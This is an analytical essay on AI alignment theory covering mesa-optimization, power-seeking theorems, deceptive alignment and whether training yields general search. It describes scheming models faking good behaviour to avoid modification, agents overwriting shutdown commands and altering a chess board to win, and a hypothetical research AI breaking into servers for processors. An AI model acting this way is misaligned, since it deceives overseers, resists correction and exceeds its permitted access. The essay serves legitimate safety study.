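*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that does its own searching. The search has to happen inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the only search happened when somebody designed it.

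Hubinger and colleagues assume that training will sometimes produce mesa-optimizers. Training tests a network only in the situations it includes, so the network's objective may differ from the intended one everywhere else. A network that searches will also pursue its own objective competently in new situations. In their example, an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. If it has learned to look for red things instead, it will navigate skilfully to other red objects once the doors are blue.

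The mismatch between objectives doesn't depend on search. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin without any search procedure. But search does affect how well a model can pursue the wrong objective. A model that works out its actions from an objective can find new ways to serve it, so it can remain competent in situations where stored reactions would fail.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a model a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Limited search isn't sufficient, since the depth-4 corridor agent headed for different places from different squares.

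Matthew Barnett's *malign generalization without internal search* argues that search isn't necessary for harm either. It describes an agent that repeatedly identifies its situation and carries out a fixed response, without ranking any options. Suppose the agent learns to land a spacecraft in simulations where the landing pad is always red. It fires one combination of thrusters when the red ground is to its left and another when the red ground is to its right. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, it makes a controlled landing in the crater. Barnett thinks such an agent could become very capable, because its responses could include subroutines as complex as proving a theorem. Some of these might search, but the fault would lie in the outer loop that chooses between them.

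Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that this is still optimization, with an objective that switches between cases, and that researchers could find such an objective inside the agent fairly easily. He also thinks, though he is unsure, that an agent needs search to be robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that calling this an objective explains nothing. If someone follows the instruction to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, we learn nothing by working out what quantity that person maximizes. This matters because a safety tool that looks for the objective behind a search could miss a fault in the outer loop.

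CoinRun supports Barnett's view that harmful behaviour can arise without search. But it provides no evidence that an agent without search could cope with people trying to stop it, a possibility closer to Hubinger's concern.

### Power as something useful for almost any goal

Money, computing power and staying in operation would help with many goals. According to the power-seeking argument, capable agents with very different goals will therefore pursue these things, possibly at people's expense.

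Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version. They define the power of a situation s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V is the exact value function for each R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present situation, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down permanently has a power of 0.5, the average value of the single random reward it will keep receiving. An agent that can settle in either of two situations has a power of 0.67, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine situations to choose from, its power is 0.9.

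The theorem is that in many environments where shutdown is possible, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means most of the versions produced by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the situations in every possible way. For example, if an agent can end up permanently in shutdown or in any of nine other situations, all with different rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in one tenth of the shuffled versions. In the rest, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown.

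The theorem covers optimal behaviour however it is computed, so the agent need not search. It applies equally to a table of correct actions, a one-step agent with exact scores, and an agent that searches to the end. It does require the agent to give weight to later rewards. Turner and colleagues compare a door that leads to a few options with one that leads to more. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so the two doors are equally likely to be the better choice when every situation's reward comes from the same distribution.

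*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability, because even superhuman agents are rarely optimal outside simple environments. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to a smaller set of outcomes, rearranging those settings would lead it to a larger set. The paper applies this to the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has five possible actions. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is retargetable, because for every reward function that makes it go down, four rearranged versions make it do something else. An agent that acts at random is also retargetable, but one that goes down whatever its settings is not.

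The result therefore holds with no lookahead, but only because it uses a very weak sense of "seeking power". A random player tends to survive in a game where few moves are fatal, but it would do nothing to get around an obstacle and would fail all three tests of goal-directedness. More worryingly, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods will make systems easier to direct towards many different goals, and therefore more retargetable. They say the step from retargetability to AI systems taking power from people is speculative.

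*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates claims that people often conflate. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. For example, money would help Thorstad in many ways, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The risk argument also requires that an agent pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and an agent may pursue some power without pursuing that much.

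Full search would close much of this gap for an agent whose single objective gave no weight to people's interests. Such an agent would take any extra power that raised its score even slightly. An agent that searches less might stop sooner, but it might not. The agent that treated means as ends never moved on from the means, and no amount of money is enough for an agent that values money for its own sake.

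Thorstad also objects to counting shuffled reward functions. In the example with nine other situations, suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a closed network of 90 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The network now contains 90 of the 99 final situations, so most reward functions favour entering it. If this would work on real agents, the danger has an easy fix. If it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would value all that sheep-counting about equally, then counting situations is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown. Turner and colleagues concede a related point, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and don't pick one at random.

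### Three ways to arrive at an instrumental step

Suppose an agent that runs experiments asks for more processors. This is an instrumental step if the processors are only a means of finishing the experiments. The agent may have simulated its schedule and found that it would miss the deadline without them. It may instead have simulated nothing and relied on an evaluator that scores having processors highly, because runs with more of them usually earned more reward in training. Or it may be copying engineers in its training data, who asked for more processors when their work ran slowly.

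A system needs deep lookahead only if it discovers the step by simulation. In the other cases, the usefulness of processors was discovered earlier, either through training or by the engineers.

The three agents would behave alike until circumstances changed. If more processors stopped helping, the searching agent would stop asking for them. The agent with the stored score would keep asking, just as the corridor agent kept heading for the old reward. The copying agent would ask whenever its situation resembled one in which an engineer had asked. GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to move toward keys in grids without doors looks like a stored or copied step.

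Most tests for power-seeking don't distinguish between these possibilities. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents playing chess against Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when the researchers told them they couldn't win by normal play. In another experiment, models that were told to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Researchers could learn more by also giving the shutdown instruction after the last problem, because a model that resists only to finish the problems would then have no reason to resist.

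How the step arises also affects which safety measures will work. MONA can stop training from reinforcing a step for its later payoff, but a step the model learned earlier by copying may persist unless the judge disapproves of it.

Search matters most for large and unprecedented bids for power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that power is a convergent goal to some extent, but that this may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Training doesn't reward agents for taking over the world, and no person has done it, so an agent would have to work out much of the plan itself, though it could copy parts from histories of coups.

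### Scheming

A scheming model behaves well in training as part of a strategy for pursuing a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and list three conditions for it. The model's goal must extend beyond the next update to its parameters. The model must also understand that training selects for a particular objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

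In the example, an agent on a small grid goes through five episodes. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. It is updated after each of the first two episodes and not after that. If it goes to B during training, the update changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three episodes.

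An agent that simulates whole episodes and scores everything beyond them at zero would have to look four episodes ahead to prefer pretending. Over one or two episodes, going straight to B is better, and over three the two strategies tie at one visit to B each. An agent that looked just one episode ahead would also pretend if its evaluator correctly valued the chance to finish training unmodified at three visits to B.

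But the agent couldn't learn that score from experience, because the benefit of pretending arrives only after training has ended. Hubinger and colleagues similarly think it would be hard for a model to discover through exploration that the threat can disappear. The model would have to reason this out or already expect it. Language models may get the idea from the many texts about AI systems that deceive their makers. A model could even act out such a story without planning anything, but the copied deception would probably fail when it required a move that wasn't in the story.

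Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, asks what kind of goal-directedness scheming needs. In a model with clean goal-directedness, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so one could in principle replace the goal and keep the machinery. In a model with messy goal-directedness, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger. People are somewhere in between, since they can plan how to do an unfamiliar task but also reach for a cookie because they happen to walk past the jar.

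Messiness can be efficient. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though those rules might fail in another market. Carlsmith therefore expects that even somewhat superhuman systems may remain messy to some extent. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because people are messy too and still seek power.

Scheming may still require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary tasks do. A helpful assistant can earn much of its reward through good habits, without considering what those habits are for. A schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will bring it power, and it must be ready to stop when that calculation changes. Carlsmith's extreme example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts well enough to win but is brittle in other ways, and it would need to be much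 more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan for power. He suggests the same could be true of more advanced systems, but calls this an intuition and doesn't press it.

A messy schemer might also be worse at its job. Carlsmith imagines two equally able workers on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and works there to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion gets in his way. If a model's values and skills are mixed like Bob's, training may favour models that like the task over models that merely pretend to. However, spies can work well for governments they despise, so this advantage may be small.

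The table shows how much of each argument applies at the extremes of lookahead depth and evaluator generality.

| Agent | A wrong goal from training | Power-seeking | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, narrow evaluator | Possible, but the agent is competent only in familiar kinds of situation | Only steps that training rewarded or people demonstrated | At most a copied routine |
| Shallow, general evaluator | The agent can pursue the goal widely if its scores stay accurate | Can recognise useful resources in new places | Possible if its scores reflect the value of avoiding modification |
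| Deep, narrow evaluator | New methods, mostly within one domain | New ways to gain an advantage within that domain | Very unlikely without knowledge of its own training |
| Deep, general evaluator | Applies in full | New methods in any domain, if the goal calls for power | Applies in full if the three conditions hold |

A shallow agent with a general evaluator could repeatedly choose steps that increase its influence, if its evaluator correctly judged the situation each step would lead to. Such an agent is easy to overlook because it has no elaborate plan for anyone to discover.

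### Would training produce general search?

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training favours a network that searches. Training can spend its effort on tuning the network's responses directly, or on giving the network an ability to search. They measure this effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of options that remain. If there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response, the total applied to each is

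(P − f(x))/N + x

P is the total effort available in training, x is how much the network searches when it acts, and f(x) is the training effort needed to produce that ability.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and training can use 500 of them to build a search that contributes 10 bits in every situation. Ten bits is equivalent to picking the best of about 1,000 options. With 10 kinds of situation, direct tuning gives 100 bits for each, while search plus the remaining tuning gives 60. With 100 kinds, direct tuning gives 10 bits for each, and search plus the remaining tuning gives 15. The two break even at 50 kinds of situation, so more varied training favours search.

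The researchers call this a toy model, and its assumption that every situation needs its own response is especially doubtful. Almost every middlegame position in chess is new, but the positions have enough in common that a Leela network can play at grandmaster level with its search switched off. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well without external search. They may still be right, since such a network could be looking ahead internally.

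John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that training will select for a search process that can take almost any goal and return a plan for it. The process he describes breaks a problem into parts instead of trying out millions of complete plans. For example, someone who wants to fit in a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, because time is scarce, then picks a shop near where they will be. Each part is a smaller planning problem, so a process that accepts many goals can be reused on the parts. Wentworth thinks training selects for compact solutions, and a single reusable planner is more compact than a separate routine for every task.

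The planner also needs rules of thumb, but these can often serve many goals. One way to produce them is to ignore some of the constraints. If we ignore the walls of a maze, we can use straight-line distance to estimate how far away any goal is. The corridor's goal-reading evaluator used a rule of this kind.

Ivan Vendrov disagrees in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. A short program that searches may take a very long time to run, whereas a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Any computation it uses to compare options can't be used to run a better set of heuristics. He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, where search may be the only good method.

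This disagreement is partly about what "search" means. Vendrov counts a process as search only if it evaluates many candidates, while Wentworth counts anything that turns a wide range of goals into plans. After reading Wentworth's post, Vendrov thought it considerably more likely that trained networks would contain search. He still rejected the argument from compactness, because training usually favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring a short program. He also thought that reusing a planner on smaller problems would help only in networks that can loop.

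*Searching for Search* explains why an ordinary transformer can't easily do this. Information passes through its layers once, in one direction, so if a calculation needs the same subroutine five times, the network has to learn five copies of it. The Sokoban network could apply the same connections repeatedly. Test-time reasoning also gives transformers a loop, because the model runs again with its earlier output as input. The four-in-a-row study suggests that a model with such a loop won't necessarily use it well.

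### A research AI that runs short of processors

In an unfinished dialogue on the Alignment Forum, Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss what general search would mean in practice. They imagine an AI system capable of a six-month machine-learning project. It needs more computing power and learns of processors on a server it isn't supposed to use. They ask whether it would look for login details, trick someone into granting access, or break in, and whether it would try another source if that failed.

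Gillen expects that a system good enough to do the research would also be inclined to do this. MacDermott thinks it could be a machine that works towards finishing a research project with the resources it has and has no inclination to hack anything. Gillen first takes this to mean a planner with a rule against certain strategies. He agrees that such a system could be stable, but thinks the rules would be as hard to instil as the right goal.

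MacDermott suggests that a system trained on human examples might learn to combine human tactics in new ways. If seizing processors isn't among those tactics, the system may never consider it. He distinguishes how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses to pursue goals. A system might plan its chess moves by search but repeat jokes it has heard without considering their effect. Likewise, it could understand how to take over a server without ever treating this as an option for its project.

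In game-program terms, MacDermott's point is about the policy prior. A system might never consider a plan even if it could predict what the plan would achieve, much as KataGo's search underexplored the moves that would have revealed the ring attack.

Gillen replies that research breaks down this separation. Researchers constantly notice that they lack some piece of knowledge, find it, and use it to continue. A system that does novel research must have practised this in thousands of different contexts, so it would be odd if the habit stopped working for knowledge about servers. He claims he could find more than ten parts of any really new six-month project that differ more from the training data than the plan to get processors does. MacDermott says he has no refutation but isn't persuaded.

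His doubts concern how systems become capable. A chess program with excellent learned scores behaves much more like a purposeful agent than one with crude scores, even if both search in the same way. Greater ability may therefore come from better stored judgements rather than more general planning. Stored knowledge can also be patchy. A language model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given her name. Gillen accepts that some facts are hard to retrieve, but thinks the habit of looking for what one needs is more general than any particular fact.

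They also consider whether training could give a system lasting habits unrelated to its goal. Suppose developers reward it for working in the style of a particular scientist. MacDermott expects this to change which ideas occur to it, so that it overlooks some effective strategies. Gillen thinks that after months of research, the system might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas and deliberately correct this if it gets in the way of the goal.

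Gillen's argument is stronger on whether the system would think of taking the processors than on whether it would take them. Ordinary gaps in knowledge carry no penalty, so training encourages a system to fill them in any way that works. But developers penalize break-ins when they catch them, so a system could consider the plan and reject it if its evaluator has learned from those penalties and applies the lesson to servers it has never seen. Applying the lesson to new servers requires evaluator generality, which more search wouldn't provide.

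The plan also doesn't need much depth. Each step is an obvious response to the last obstacle, and the system can try one source, see it fail, and try another. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. This fits Gillen's expectation that a habit of overcoming obstacles will carry over to obstacles that people put there on purpose. But trial and error with very little lookahead could produce the same behaviour.
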